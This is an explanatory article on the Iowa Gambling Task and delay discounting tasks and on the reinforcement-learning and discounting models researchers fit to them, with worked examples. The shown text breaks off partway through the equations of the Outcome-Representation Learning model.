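# The Iowa Gambling Task and Delay Discounting: Fitting and Comparing Computational Models of Impulsive Choice

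## The two tasks and the data they produce

The Iowa Gambling Task (IGT) and the delay discounting task are laboratory tests of how people choose when the option that looks better now leaves them worse off later. In the IGT, a person draws about 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks and must learn by trial and error which decks pay in the long run. In a delay discounting task, the person repeatedly chooses between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum after a wait. Psychologists and psychiatrists use both tasks to study impulsivity, roughly the tendency to favor an immediate reward over a better outcome, though they disagree about how much of it either task captures.

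The IGT began as a test for one kind of brain injury, but researchers have since used it with many other groups. Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, pooled the records of 1,428 people from 45 datasets. They list people with schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and drug dependence, as well as traffic offenders and prison inmates, among the groups researchers have tested. Delay discounting is similarly widely used, including by economists and management researchers.

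Each task produces a list of a person's choices. A researcher can count the choices to get a score, or fit a computational model to them. The model is an equation for how the person might be choosing, and fitting it means adjusting its parameters until it predicts the person's choices as well as possible.

### Four decks of cards

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the IGT to detect a decision-making impairment that existing laboratory tests had missed. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, often keep their intelligence but repeatedly make ruinous decisions, especially in their personal and social lives. One patient, E.V.R., had perfect scores on a standard test of flexible rule-following, a sound memory, and normal answers to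 written social dilemmas, although his impairment was obvious in his daily life.

The participant sits in front of four decks that look the same, with a $2,000 loan of play money. The experimenter explains that the game will involve turning many cards, that the aim is to make as much profit on the loan as possible, and that the participant may switch decks at any time. The experimenter doesn't reveal what the decks contain or how many cards there will be, and stops the game after the hundredth card. Every card pays some money, and some also carry a penalty. The participant learns the amounts only after turning the card.

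| Deck | Pay per card | Loss cards in every ten | Size of each loss | Total losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $150 to $350 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $25 to $75 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as decks C and D, but after penalties they lose an average of $25 a card, while C and D earn $25. The decks also differ in how often they produce losses, which strongly affects what a player sees early on. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Clinical Version of the Iowa Gambling Task Relevant*, print the first ten cards of each deck in order. Deck A has its first loss at the third card. Deck B has none until the ninth, so a player is $800 up after eight cards from that deck and then loses $1,250 on the next.

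Players cannot calculate each deck's net gain or loss as they play, so they have to form an impression of it. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not say how much each deck had earned or lost overall.

The usual summary of a game is the net score, which is the number of cards from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, (C + D) − (A + B). Someone who takes 70 good cards and 30 bad ones scores +40, and someone who picks at random ends near zero. Researchers often compute the score separately for five blocks of 20 cards, which gives a rough learning curve.

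In the 1994 experiment, the 44 healthy controls, aged 20 to 79, sampled all four decks, preferred A and B for a while, and then switched to C and D with occasional returns. E.V.R. and six patients like him began similarly but kept going back to A and B. Their net scores were negative, while the controls' were positive. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain scored like the healthy controls, although several had memory defects, so brain injury in general does not explain the result. Bechara and colleagues tested E.V.R. again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, and he did no better, whereas the healthy people they retested improved.

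The sample was tiny, and Bechara and colleagues chose the patients partly because they already had a record of abnormal decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the task can detect this kind of patient, but weaker evidence about what damage to this region does to people in general.

After a heavy loss, the patients avoided the deck for a while, as the controls did, and then returned to it after a few more cards, so the losses did register. In *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions*, Bechara, Tranel and Damasio (2000) tested a reversed game, in which the good decks carried high immediate penalties and even higher later rewards. Patients who craved rewards or did not mind punishment should have done well, but the patients chose the bad decks again. Their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, did not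 differ significantly from that of controls after a win or a loss, and they kept returning to the bad decks even when these were made worse. Bechara, Tranel and Damasio concluded that the patients were short-sighted about future consequences, both good and bad.

Comparisons of IGT results need to account for the payoffs, which differ between versions of the task. In a scheme that Bechara and Hanna Damasio introduced in 2002, the net result of a bad deck falls by $150 with each further block of ten cards, from −$250 in the first block to −$1,000 in the sixth, while that of a good deck rises by $25, from $250 to $375. The commercial clinical version also widens the gap in this way. Players therefore get stronger evidence about which decks are better as they continue, so a net score of +20 under such a scheme is not equivalent to +20 on the original task.

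*Data from 617 Healthy Participants Performing the Iowa Gambling Task*, by Steingroever, Fridberg and colleagues, pools ten studies with a mixture of methods typical of the field. Of the participants, 90 played the original scheme with its fixed order of cards, 330 played a version with a shuffled order and a constant $50 loss in deck C, and 197 played the version with changing payoffs. The games ran to 95, 100 or 150 cards. Some players could earn a bonus that depended on their winnings, and others got only course credit. Steingroever and colleagues offer the pool as a large control group for other studies but warn that such differences may have affected how people played.

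Each player's data contain the deck chosen on each trial, coded 1 to 4, and the amounts won and lost. They contain no outcomes for the other three decks because neither the player nor the researcher saw those cards.

### Money now or money later

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's value to a person as the wait for it grows. Each trial of the task offers a smaller-sooner option and a larger-later option. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, give the example of $100 today or $150 in three months. A single choice shows little more than which of the two options the person values more. Researchers therefore look for the indifference point, the amount today that the person values exactly as much as the later reward.

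One way to find the indifference point is titration, which keeps the later reward fixed and raises or lowers the immediate amount after each answer. Suppose the later reward is $100 in 30 days. The computer first offers $50 today, and the person chooses to wait. It then offers $75, which the person takes. The person waits when offered $62.50 and then $68.75, but takes $71.88. Each change in the offer is half the size of the one before. After these five questions, the indifference point must lie between $68.75 and $71.88, or about $70. The researcher repeats this for delays of a week, six months and a year to get a set of indifference points that shows how value falls with delay.

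Calculating a discount rate from an indifference point requires assuming how value falls with delay. The usual assumption is a hyperbola, V = A / (1 + kD), where V is the value today, A the later reward, D the delay in days and k the discount rate. People who discount more steeply have a higher k. If $100 in 30 days is worth $70 today, k is (100/70 − 1)/30, or about 0.014.

The same algebra makes it possible to skip the titration. Take the choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days. It is a toss-up for someone to whom $75 in 61 days is worth exactly $55, and that requires

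k = (75/55 − 1) / 61 ≈ 0.006.

A person with a lower rate than this should wait, since at k = 0.001, for example, the later $75 is worth about $71 today. A person with a higher rate should take the $55, since at k = 0.025 the later $75 is worth only about $30. Each answer therefore shows whether a person's discount rate is above or below the question's toss-up rate, and a set of questions with different toss-up rates can narrow down that person's rate.

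Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, used this idea with 56 heroin users and 60 controls of similar age. The immediate sums ran from $11 to $80, the later ones from $25 to $85, and the delays from a week to six months. So that the choices had real consequences, each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they chose on one randomly drawn trial. On average, the heroin users' discount rates were twice those of the controls. Their choices became the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, whose 27 items cover nine toss-up rates, each at three sizes of reward. The sizes vary because people often discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

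Five of the 27 items show the range:

| Today | Later | Wait in days | Discount rate at which the choice is a toss-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 | 117 | 0.00016 |
| $47 | $50 | 160 | 0.0004 |
| $55 | $75 | 61 | 0.006 |
| $14 | $25 | 19 | 0.041 |
| $31 | $85 | 7 | 0.25 |

Almost anyone would take the $54 and wait a week for the $85. Between these two items, the toss-up rate rises by a factor of roughly 2.5 at each step. Participants do not see this progression because the questionnaire prints the items in a mixed order. In *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders*, the same people took this questionnaire and the IGT, and the order of the questionnaire's items is unrelated to the amounts, their ratio, the delay or the toss-up rate.

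To score the questionnaire, the researcher sorts the items by toss-up rate and finds where the person switches from taking the money today to waiting. The person's k is the geometric midpoint (the square root of the product) of the rates on either side of the switch. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the manual for the scoring program beezdiscounting, describes a respondent who, for small rewards, took the immediate sum on every item up to 0.016 and waited from 0.041 upwards, which gives a k of about 0.026. For medium and large rewards, the same respondent switched one step later, which gives about 0.064 each time. The geometric mean of the three values is 0.047. A second, far more patient respondent has a k of 0.0006, about 75 times lower.

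Ratios this large are common with k, and a few people with very high rates can dominate a plain average, so most researchers analyse the logarithm of k. The sign can be reversed, as in *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity* (2025), which uses −ln(k) so that a higher score means more willingness to wait.

The manual recommends two other figures: the share of items on which the person waited (7 of 27 for the impatient respondent above), which needs no formula, and the share of answers that agree with the estimated k. If the second share is low, there was no clean switch, and the estimated k means little.

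The questionnaire is quick and common. Of the 20 samples of young people in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (2025), seven used it or a Chinese adaptation, and two used a titration task. It is also coarse, with only nine steps, and someone who takes the immediate money on every item gets the top value of 0.25 whether their true rate is 0.3 or 3.

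### Learning from feedback and choosing from a description

In a discounting task, the person sees everything relevant to each choice, two amounts and a delay, and gets no feedback after answering. Even if one of the choices pays out, the money comes after the task is over, so the person cannot learn from it during the task. In the IGT, the player starts with no information about the decks and learns about them only by turning cards.

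*Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* (Ahn, Haines and Zhang, 2017) describes software that fits models to both tasks, and lists the data columns it needs. For delay discounting, these are the two amounts, the two delays and the choice. The amounts and delays are set before the person answers. For the IGT, the columns are the choice, the gain and the loss, and the gain and loss result from the choice. A researcher could shuffle a person's 27 delay discounting answers and get the same k. But a model of the IGT tries to explain how the outcome of one draw changes the next, so shuffling a person's 100 draws would destroy the information it needs.

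The two tasks therefore measure different things. Researchers can use the IGT to estimate a learning rate, which is how far one outcome moves a deck's expected value, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The standard discounting task has no outcomes to learn from, so researchers use it to estimate a discount rate instead. They can't estimate a discount rate from the IGT, at least not in the same sense. The "future" that Bechara and colleagues had in mind is the next few dozen cards, which take minutes, whereas the delays in the questionnaire are up to six months.

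Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for patients too. *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders and Human Decision Making Deficits* (Yechiam, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2004) cites work by Leland and Grafman in which the gap between ventromedial patients and controls disappeared once the task described the options and required no learning. This is a single study of a rare kind of patient, so it is weak evidence on its own. The same comparison is possible within the IGT family, because the HED Task Catalog's entry *Iowa Gambling Task* includes a version in which the experimenter states the odds, so that choices no longer depend on what the player has learned.

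### Why researchers fit models as well as counting choices

Players who choose very differently can have the same net score. One player might draw 50 cards from B and 50 from D, the two decks with rare losses, and another might draw 25 from each deck, yet both have a net score of zero. Lin and colleagues therefore add a second score, (B + D) − (A + C), which is high for people who prefer decks with rare losses. The first player scores +100 on this measure and the second scores 0. But it is still a count of cards and does not explain why anyone drew them.

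Yechiam and colleagues describe three quite different ways to do badly at the IGT:

- A player may care a lot about wins and little about losses, and so prefer the decks that pay $100.
- A player may weigh losses normally but give too much weight to the latest cards. Deck B then looks good again soon after its one large penalty, since nine cards in ten from it are pure gain.
- A player may have learned perfectly well which decks are better and choose erratically anyway, out of boredom, tiredness or lack of interest.

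Yechiam and colleagues fitted data from ten studies with a model that has separate parameters for the weight people give to gains versus losses, the weight they give to recent cards, and how consistently they choose. Groups with similarly poor scores had different parameter values. Chronic cocaine users differed from their controls mainly in giving more weight to gains, and chronic cannabis users in giving more weight to recent cards. Adolescents with Asperger's syndrome paid relatively more attention to losses than their controls did, and chose erratically. If the model is right, similarly low scores have different explanations in different groups, but Yechiam and colleagues acknowledge that other models could lead to other conclusions.

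The parameters of such a model are numbers estimated for each person, and each stands for one part of how that person decides. Examples are the discount rate k and the learning rate. Almost every model of either task also has a choice consistency parameter, often called the inverse temperature, which measures how reliably a person chooses the option with the highest value under the model.

A model needs it because people do not answer like calculators. Ballard and colleagues point out that people faced with similar choices do not always choose alike, and sometimes take the option that is worth less to them. Under a strict rule of always taking the better option, one stray answer in 27 would have a probability of zero, and the researcher would have to throw out the model or the person. The softmax rule avoids this by turning values into probabilities. For two options it is

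P(later) = exp(β·V_later) / [exp(β·V_later) + exp(β·V_sooner)],

where the V's are the subjective values of the two options and β is choice consistency. Only the difference between the values matters. For the IGT the formula is the same, with four terms in the denominator, one for each deck.

In the earlier choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, a person with a discount rate of 0.01 values the later reward at 75/(1 + 0.01 × 61), or about $46.60. That is $8.40 less than the $55 available today. If β is 0, the values have no influence and the person waits half the time. The person waits about 30 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, and about once in 4,500 choices if β is 1. The discount rate is the same in all three cases, and only how strictly the person acts on it changes.

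The size of β depends on the units. Recomputing the example in cents means dividing β by 100 to get the same probabilities, so β values from studies with different currencies or stakes are not directly comparable. A low β may mean that a person was tired or not paying attention, but it may also mean that they followed a sensible rule that the model leaves out. In both cases, the model fails to predict some of their choices, which lowers β.

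## Models that learn the value of each card deck

To predict choices in the IGT, the softmax formula needs a current value for each of the four decks. The player never sees these values, so the model has to estimate them from the wins and losses the player has met so far. Most models work in three steps. After each card, the model turns the outcome into a subjective value, uses that value to update its expectation for the deck (a running estimate of how good the deck is), and converts the four expectations into the probabilities of choosing each deck next. Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015), in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*, call these steps the motivational, cognitive and response processes. The expectations usually start at zero because the player begins with no knowledge of the decks.

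Researchers have written several formulas for each step and can combine them freely. The four most important combinations here are the Expectancy Valence model, two versions of the Prospect Valence Learning (PVL) model, and a later revision called PVL2.

### The Expectancy Valence model

The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Julie Stout proposed the Expectancy Valence model in 2002. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013) reported in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task* that it was still the most popular model of IGT data. The model has one parameter for each step.

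The subjective value u of the card on trial t is a weighted average of the win and the loss:

u(t) = (1 − w)·win(t) − w·loss(t)

The attention weight w ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the player attends to losses. The card in deck B that pays $100 and costs $1,250 has a value of −575 at w = 0.5 and −170 at w = 0.2.

A low w is enough by itself to make someone play badly. On their totals over ten cards, the bad decks and the good ones are equally attractive when

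(1 − w)·1000 − w·1250 = (1 − w)·500 − w·250,

which gives w = 1/3. Players with a lower weight than that will on average value the bad decks more highly, even if they have learned the payoffs perfectly.

The second step is the delta rule, which psychologists also call the Rescorla–Wagner rule. For the deck the player has just chosen,

E(t) = E(t−1) + A·[u(t) − E(t−1)]

where E is the deck's expectation. The term in brackets is the prediction error, or surprise: how far the card turned out better or worse than the player expected. A is the learning rate, and the other three decks stay where they were. If A is 0.2, the latest card from a deck makes up 20 per cent of its expectation, the card before that 16 per cent, the one before that about 13 per cent, and so on back to the start.

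A high learning rate means that recent cards count much more than older ones, so it is not a sign that someone learns well. When Yechiam and colleagues fitted the model to patients with ventromedial damage, the patients had a significantly higher learning rate than their controls and chose more erratically. Healthy people with an average age of 77 instead gave more weight to gains than young adults did, but chose more consistently.

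The last step is the softmax rule, with a choice consistency that changes during the game:

β(t) = (t/10)^c

On trial 10, β is 1 for everybody. If c is 0.5, β rises to about 3.2 by trial 100, and if c is −0.5, it falls to about 0.3. In *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008) suggest that a rise reflects growing experience with the task and a fall reflects boredom or fatigue. Because c describes only the trend, somebody with c = 0 chooses with the same consistency throughout, not at random. Yechiam and Busemeyer also tried a version with an extra parameter for the overall level of β, but it did not fit better.

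Papers define w in opposite ways, which can mislead readers who compare them. In the formula above, as in the 2002 model, w is the weight on losses, but Yechiam and colleagues use it for the weight on gains. A value of 0.7 therefore describes a cautious player in the first convention and a reward-seeking one in the second.

### Curved payoffs in the Prospect Valence Learning model

The Expectancy Valence model treats value as proportional to money. Decks A and B have the same totals over ten cards, as do C and D, so the model gives both decks in a pair the same average value, whatever w is. Real players distinguish between the decks in a pair. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) reports that, of 394 healthy players, 139 took at least 65 per cent of their cards from B and D, the two decks with rare losses. Only 54 took that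 large a share from the two good decks, C and D, and 18 from the two bad ones, A and B.

The PVL model replaces the weighted average with a formula from prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It first works out the net outcome x of the card, the win minus the loss, and then sets

u = x^α if x is zero or more,

u = −λ·|x|^α if x is negative.

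The exponent α is outcome sensitivity. At α = 1, subjective value grows in proportion to the money. At α = 0, the amount doesn't matter, so every net win is worth 1 and every net loss −λ. Values in between give diminishing sensitivity, where each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The parameter λ is loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. At λ = 1, they count the same, and at λ = 0, the player ignores losses.

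Papers use several names for α. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers call it the shape parameter, and *Decision-making deficits in obsessive-compulsive disorder are associated with abnormality of recency* calls it "feedback sensitivity". Most papers limit α to a maximum of 1, but the hBayesDM software of Ahn and colleagues allows values up to 2. When α is above 1, a large outcome counts for more than its size in money.

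The curve changes how the decks compare. Suppose α is 0.5, λ is 2, and payoffs are in units of $100. Nine of every ten cards from deck B then have a value of 1. The tenth has a net payoff of −11.5 and a value of −2 × √11.5, or −6.78. The ten values sum to 2.2, although the cards lose $250 in total. Deck A also loses $250 over ten cards, but its losses are spread over five smaller penalties, which the square root shrinks much less, so its values sum to −6.9. A person with these parameters would find deck B mildly attractive and deck A strongly unattractive.

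### Updating only the chosen deck, or letting every deck fade

The original PVL model also changed the second step. In place of the delta rule it uses the decay rule, which the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth put forward in 1998:

E(t) = A·E(t−1) + u(t) for the chosen deck,

E(t) = A·E(t−1) for the other three.

In the version often called PVL-Decay, every deck keeps only a share A of its value from one trial to the next, and the chosen deck then adds the full subjective value of the new card.

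Yechiam and Busemeyer connect the two rules to an old disagreement about memory. Under an interference theory, a memory changes only when a relevant event disturbs it, so what a player knows about deck B does not change until they draw from deck B again. Under a decay theory, memories weaken with time alone.

To compare the delta and decay rules, suppose a player takes two cards from deck B. Both win $100, but the second also carries the $1,250 penalty, as can happen in versions of the task that shuffle the cards. With α = 0.5 and λ = 2 again, the subjective values are 1 and −6.78. Let A be 0.2 in the delta rule and 0.8 in the decay rule.

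Under the delta rule, deck B's value goes from 0 to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and then to 0.2 + 0.2 × (−6.78 − 0.2), or about −1.20. Under the decay rule, it goes from 0 to 1, and then to 0.8 × 1 − 6.78, or about −5.98.

If the other three decks stay at zero and β is 1, a value of E for deck B gives a probability of e^E / (e^E + 3) of choosing it next.

| | Delta rule, A = 0.2 | Decay rule, A = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
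| Value of deck B after the win | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Chance of choosing B next | 28.9% | 47.5% |
| Value of deck B after the penalty | −1.20 | −5.98 |
| Chance of choosing B next | 9.2% | 0.08% |

Before the first card, the chance of choosing deck B is 25 per cent. The player who learns by the delta rule becomes cautious about deck B, while the one who learns by the decay rule almost stops choosing it.

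Most of this contrast comes from scale. The decay values are exactly five times the delta values, because the decay rule adds the whole of each new outcome where the delta rule adds a fifth of it. With β at 0.2 instead of 1, the decay rule would give the same 28.9 and 9.2 per cent as the delta rule. As Yechiam and Busemeyer point out, a repeated payoff u builds up under the decay rule to u/(1 − A). Here a long run of $100 wins would raise the value of deck B towards 5, whereas the delta rule would never take it above 1. A higher A thus both makes the player remember longer and inflates the values, which is one source of the trade-offs between parameters that complicate fitting these models.

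Dai and colleagues object that the decay rule can inflate a deck's value even after a card worth less than that value. If A is 0.9, a deck has a value of 10 and the next card has a value of 5, the rule raises the deck's value to 14. Yechiam and Busemeyer tested a constrained decay rule, which prevents this by multiplying each new outcome by (1 − A). For a deck that the player chooses every time, this is the same as the delta rule with a learning rate of 1 − A.

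After that correction, the two rules still differ in how they treat the decks the player doesn't choose. Suppose the player in the example avoids deck B for the next ten cards. Under the delta rule, which updates only the chosen deck, its value stays at −1.20. Under the decay rule, its value shrinks from −5.98 to −0.64, so the player may well go back without having learned anything new about the deck. The patients of Bechara and colleagues returned to decks in a similar way.

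For decks with a positive value, fading has the opposite effect. The values of unused decks drift towards zero while new outcomes replenish the value of the deck in use, so the rule favors staying with the same deck. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013), in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation*, see this as a flaw, because a single number then represents both how good a deck is and how often the player has recently chosen it. They fitted both rules to data from 35 students, who changed decks on about 62 of 100 cards. Simulated players changed decks more often than the students under the delta rule and less often under the decay rule. These mismatches suggest that repetition needs its own term in the model.

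### One letter, two opposite meanings

Both rules often use the letter A for a parameter between 0 and 1, but with opposite meanings. In the delta rule, A is the learning rate, the share of the surprise that the player takes in. In the decay rule, it is the retention rate, the share of the old value that the player keeps. At A = 0.9, a player under the delta rule remembers little except the last card from each deck, while a player under the decay rule forgets slowly.

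The parameter labels can be confusing. In hBayesDM, A is the "learning rate" in PVL-Delta and the "decay rate" in PVL-Decay, though a high decay rate means little decay. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers call both parameters the recency parameter, write them as a, and warn that the interpretation reverses between models. They use capital A for the exponent that other papers call α.

If a paper reports a higher A in patients than in controls, the reader has to check which rule it used before concluding anything about the patients' memory. Subtracting a retention rate from 1 makes it run in the same direction as a learning rate, as with the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. The two are still only roughly comparable, because the rule with a retention rate changes the values of all four decks after each choice, while the rule with a learning rate changes only the value of the chosen deck.

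A higher learning rate makes a deck's value fall further after a loss but recover in fewer wins. In the example, the penalty lowers deck B's value to −3.83 if the learning rate is 0.6, and two winning cards bring it back above zero. With a rate of 0.2, the value falls less but needs four winning cards to recover. But the value recovers only if the player chooses the deck again, and at −3.83 that is unlikely unless choice consistency is low.

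### Why researchers built PVL-Delta

The decay rule often predicts a player's next choice better than the delta rule does. Yechiam and Busemeyer suspected that some of this advantage came from flexibility, since a rule that changes every deck's value on every trial can more closely follow the quirks of one person's choices. They had people play several simpler games, then used each person's parameters from one game to predict that person's choices in another. The decay rule fit better within a game but predicted choices in other games poorly. Its parameters were also less consistent for the same person from game to game, which is a serious weakness if they are meant to measure traits.

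The Expectancy Valence model had the more portable learning rule but a subjective value that could not tell deck A from deck B. PVL-Delta takes what looked best from each side. Its utility, with outcome sensitivity and loss aversion, comes from PVL, and its delta rule comes from Expectancy Valence. Choice consistency is constant over the game, as in PVL:

β = 3^c − 1

with c between 0 and 5. At c = 0, β is 0 and the player chooses at random, at about 0.63 it is 1, as in the example, and at 5 it is 242, which makes the player take the highest-valued deck practically every time. This c is a level, unlike the c of the Expectancy Valence model, and the two are not comparable.

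The combination came from *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008), in which Woo-Young Ahn, Busemeyer and two colleagues crossed the two utilities, the two learning rules and the two forms of choice consistency to make eight models. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers summarize the outcome differently in their two 2013 articles. In one, they write that the study recommends the prospect utility with the delta rule and a changing consistency. In the other, they write that PVL-Delta, which has constant consistency, was best at predicting whole games on a new sequence of payoffs. Both versions pair the prospect utility with the delta rule.

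PVL-Delta's four parameters are meant to separate four reasons for playing as one does:

| Parameter | Meant to capture | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome sensitivity (α) | How much the size of a win or loss matters | Only winning or losing counts | Value keeps pace with the money |
| Loss aversion (λ) | The weight of net losses against net gains | Losses hardly register | Losses outweigh equal gains |
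| Learning rate (A) | How far one card moves a deck's value | Long memory, slow change | Short memory, fast change |
| Choice consistency (c) | How closely choices follow the values | Nearly random choice | The best-looking deck nearly every time |

A good fit does not show that a model's parameters measure the psychological processes they are named after. To check this, Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers ran a test of selective influence, in which each experimental manipulation aimed to shift one parameter and leave the others unchanged. The manipulations worked for all but one parameter. This is better evidence for the parameter labels than most psychological models have, but it comes from differences between experimental conditions and is weaker evidence that one person's estimates are accurate. Wetzels, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2010) had already shown that even the three-parameter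 Expectancy Valence model is difficult to fit to a single player's data.

The three researchers also simulated PVL-Delta with 60 evenly spaced values of each parameter to see what kinds of play the model can generate. It produced a preference for the good decks and a preference for the decks with rare losses, but not the preference for the bad decks that a minority of players show.

### Valuing wins and losses separately in PVL2

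In both PVL versions the player reacts only to the net outcome of a card. Most penalties in deck C are $50, the same as its pay, so the card nets zero and its subjective value is zero, however loss-averse the player is. Dai and colleagues doubted that people feel neutral about such a card, since the sting of the loss may exceed the pleasure of the win. Their utility applies the exponent to the win and the loss first and combines them afterwards:

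u(t) = win(t)^α − λ·loss(t)^α

With α = 0.5 and λ = 2, the $50 win is worth 0.71 and the $50 loss −1.41, so the card has a value of −0.71. These negative values add up over a deck with frequent penalties. The following table gives the total value of ten cards from each deck, in units of $100. PVL and PVL2 use the same α and λ, and Expectancy Valence is given equal weights on wins and losses.

| Deck | Cash result | Expectancy Valence | PVL | PVL2 |
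|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.50 | −1.25 | −6.85 | −5.65 |
| B | −2.50 | −1.25 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| C | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.04 | 0.10 |
| D | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.54 | 3.91 |

Under PVL, deck C is nearly as attractive as deck D, and deck B is less attractive than either. Under PVL2, deck C is worth almost nothing, and the player most prefers D and B. The same two parameter values thus describe a player who prefers the good decks (C and D) under PVL but the decks with rare losses (B and D) under PVL2. Estimates of loss aversion from the two models should not be compared, even though their formulas look alike.

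Dai and colleagues combined their utility with the decay rule and a constant choice consistency. Later papers call this combination PVL2. They chose it from 18 candidates, which they fitted to 26 opiate users and 27 controls. Everyone played both the IGT and the Soochow Gambling Task, a similar task in which the bad decks win four times in five and the good decks lose four times in five. PVL2 fitted best in both tasks and gave the most similar estimates for the same person across them. However, the sample was small, and later comparisons have favored newer models.

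The 18 candidates included a mixed updating rule that Dai and colleagues had designed to fix a problem they saw in the decay rule. Every deck first loses a share D of its value, and the chosen deck's remaining value is then updated with the delta rule. With D = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, a deck valued at 10 that yields a card worth 5 drops to 9 and then to 8.2, whereas under the decay rule its value would rise despite the disappointing card. The plain decay rule still fitted better than the mixed rule.

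## Models that add loss frequency, repetition and exploration

In all the models so far, players choose decks by their estimated value. Real players also behave in ways that value explains badly. They prefer decks with rare losses. A curved payoff function can imitate this preference, but only by changing how much the size of every win and loss matters. Players also repeat or switch decks for reasons that have little to do with payoffs. Early in the game, many take one card from each deck in turn. *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* (Ligneul, 2019) documented this pattern in a large sample.

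Three later models give these habits terms of their own. All three keep the softmax rule and change what goes into it.

### A separate term for repetition: Value-Plus-Perseveration

To separate a deck's worth from the habit of returning to it, which the decay rule mixes, Worthy and colleagues keep two numbers for each deck in their Value-Plus-Perseveration (VPP) model. The expected value E comes from PVL-Delta without any change. The perseveration strength P follows a rule of its own:

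P(t) = k·P(t−1) + ε_pos for the chosen deck, if the card's net outcome is zero or more,

P(t) = k·P(t−1) + ε_neg for the chosen deck, if the net outcome is negative,

P(t) = k·P(t−1) for the other three decks.

This is the decay rule with a fixed amount in place of the card's value. The model then puts a weighted average of E and P, V = w·E + (1 − w)·P, into the softmax rule.

Suppose k is 0.5, ε_pos is 0.4 and ε_neg is −0.6. Three winning cards in a row from one deck raise its perseveration strength, P, to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. A losing card lowers it to −0.25. If the player then chooses other decks, P shrinks to −0.125 and then to −0.06, so the tendency to avoid the deck fades within a few trials. The size of a loss doesn't affect P. A net loss of $50 from deck A has the same effect on it as a net loss of $1,150 from deck B, and only E reflects the difference.

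VPP has eight free parameters. Four are those of PVL-Delta. The other four should respond to these patterns in a player's choices:

| Parameter | Pattern in the choices |
|---|---|
| ε_pos | How often the player draws from the same deck again after a net win |
| ε_neg | How often the player draws from the same deck again after a net loss |
| k | Whether draws from several trials ago still affect the next choice |
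| w | Whether choices follow the decks' payoffs or the player's own recent choices |

At w = 1 the model reduces to PVL-Delta. With a low w, a positive ε_pos and a negative ε_neg, it approximates win-stay, lose-shift, a much simpler strategy in which the player stays with a deck after a win and switches after a loss. Worthy and colleagues also fitted that strategy as a model with two parameters, the probability of staying after a win and the probability of shifting after a loss. They doubted that it could fully explain players' choices, because a player who follows it ignores how good each deck has been.

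To test VPP, they simulated 1,000 games with parameter values drawn from those they had estimated for their students. The simulated players changed decks on 61.75 cards on average, almost exactly as often as the students did, and took slightly more cards from the good decks than the students did. Because the parameters came from the same students' choices, the match shows that the model can reproduce the amount of switching, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict what new players will do.

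Ligneul criticizes VPP for having eight free parameters when a game has only 100 choices. Several of these parameters can also explain the same next choice. For example, a player may leave deck B after the big penalty because of high loss aversion, a high learning rate or a strongly negative ε_neg. The explanations differ only in their effects on later choices, because a low E lasts until the player draws from the deck again, while a negative P fades on its own.

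### Win frequency and reversal: Outcome-Representation Learning

Nathaniel Haines and two colleagues proposed the Outcome-Representation Learning (ORL) model in 2018. According to Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues, it aims to capture four ways people can behave in the task. They can learn differently from gains and losses, prefer decks that win often, stay with a deck or leave it whatever the outcome, and reverse their preference after a large loss, as many players do with deck B.

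The equations below follow *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task* (Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues, 2022). Each deck has three running numbers. One is the expected value EV, which the delta rule updates using the card's net outcome x, with no utility curve or loss aversion. The learning rate A is the reward rate A_rew if x is zero or more, and the punishment rate A_pun if x is negative.

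The expected win frequency EF uses the same rule and the same two rates, but it replaces the amount with its sign:

EF(t+1) = EF(t) + A·[sgn(x(t)) − EF(t)] for the chosen deck,

where sgn(x) is 1 for a net win, 0 for a card that breaks even and −1 for a net loss. The three other decks move in the opposite direction. After a win on the chosen deck, the win frequency of each of them moves toward −1/3, and after a loss toward +1/3:

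EF(t+1) = EF(t) + A′·[−sgn(x(t))/3 − EF(t)] for the other decks.

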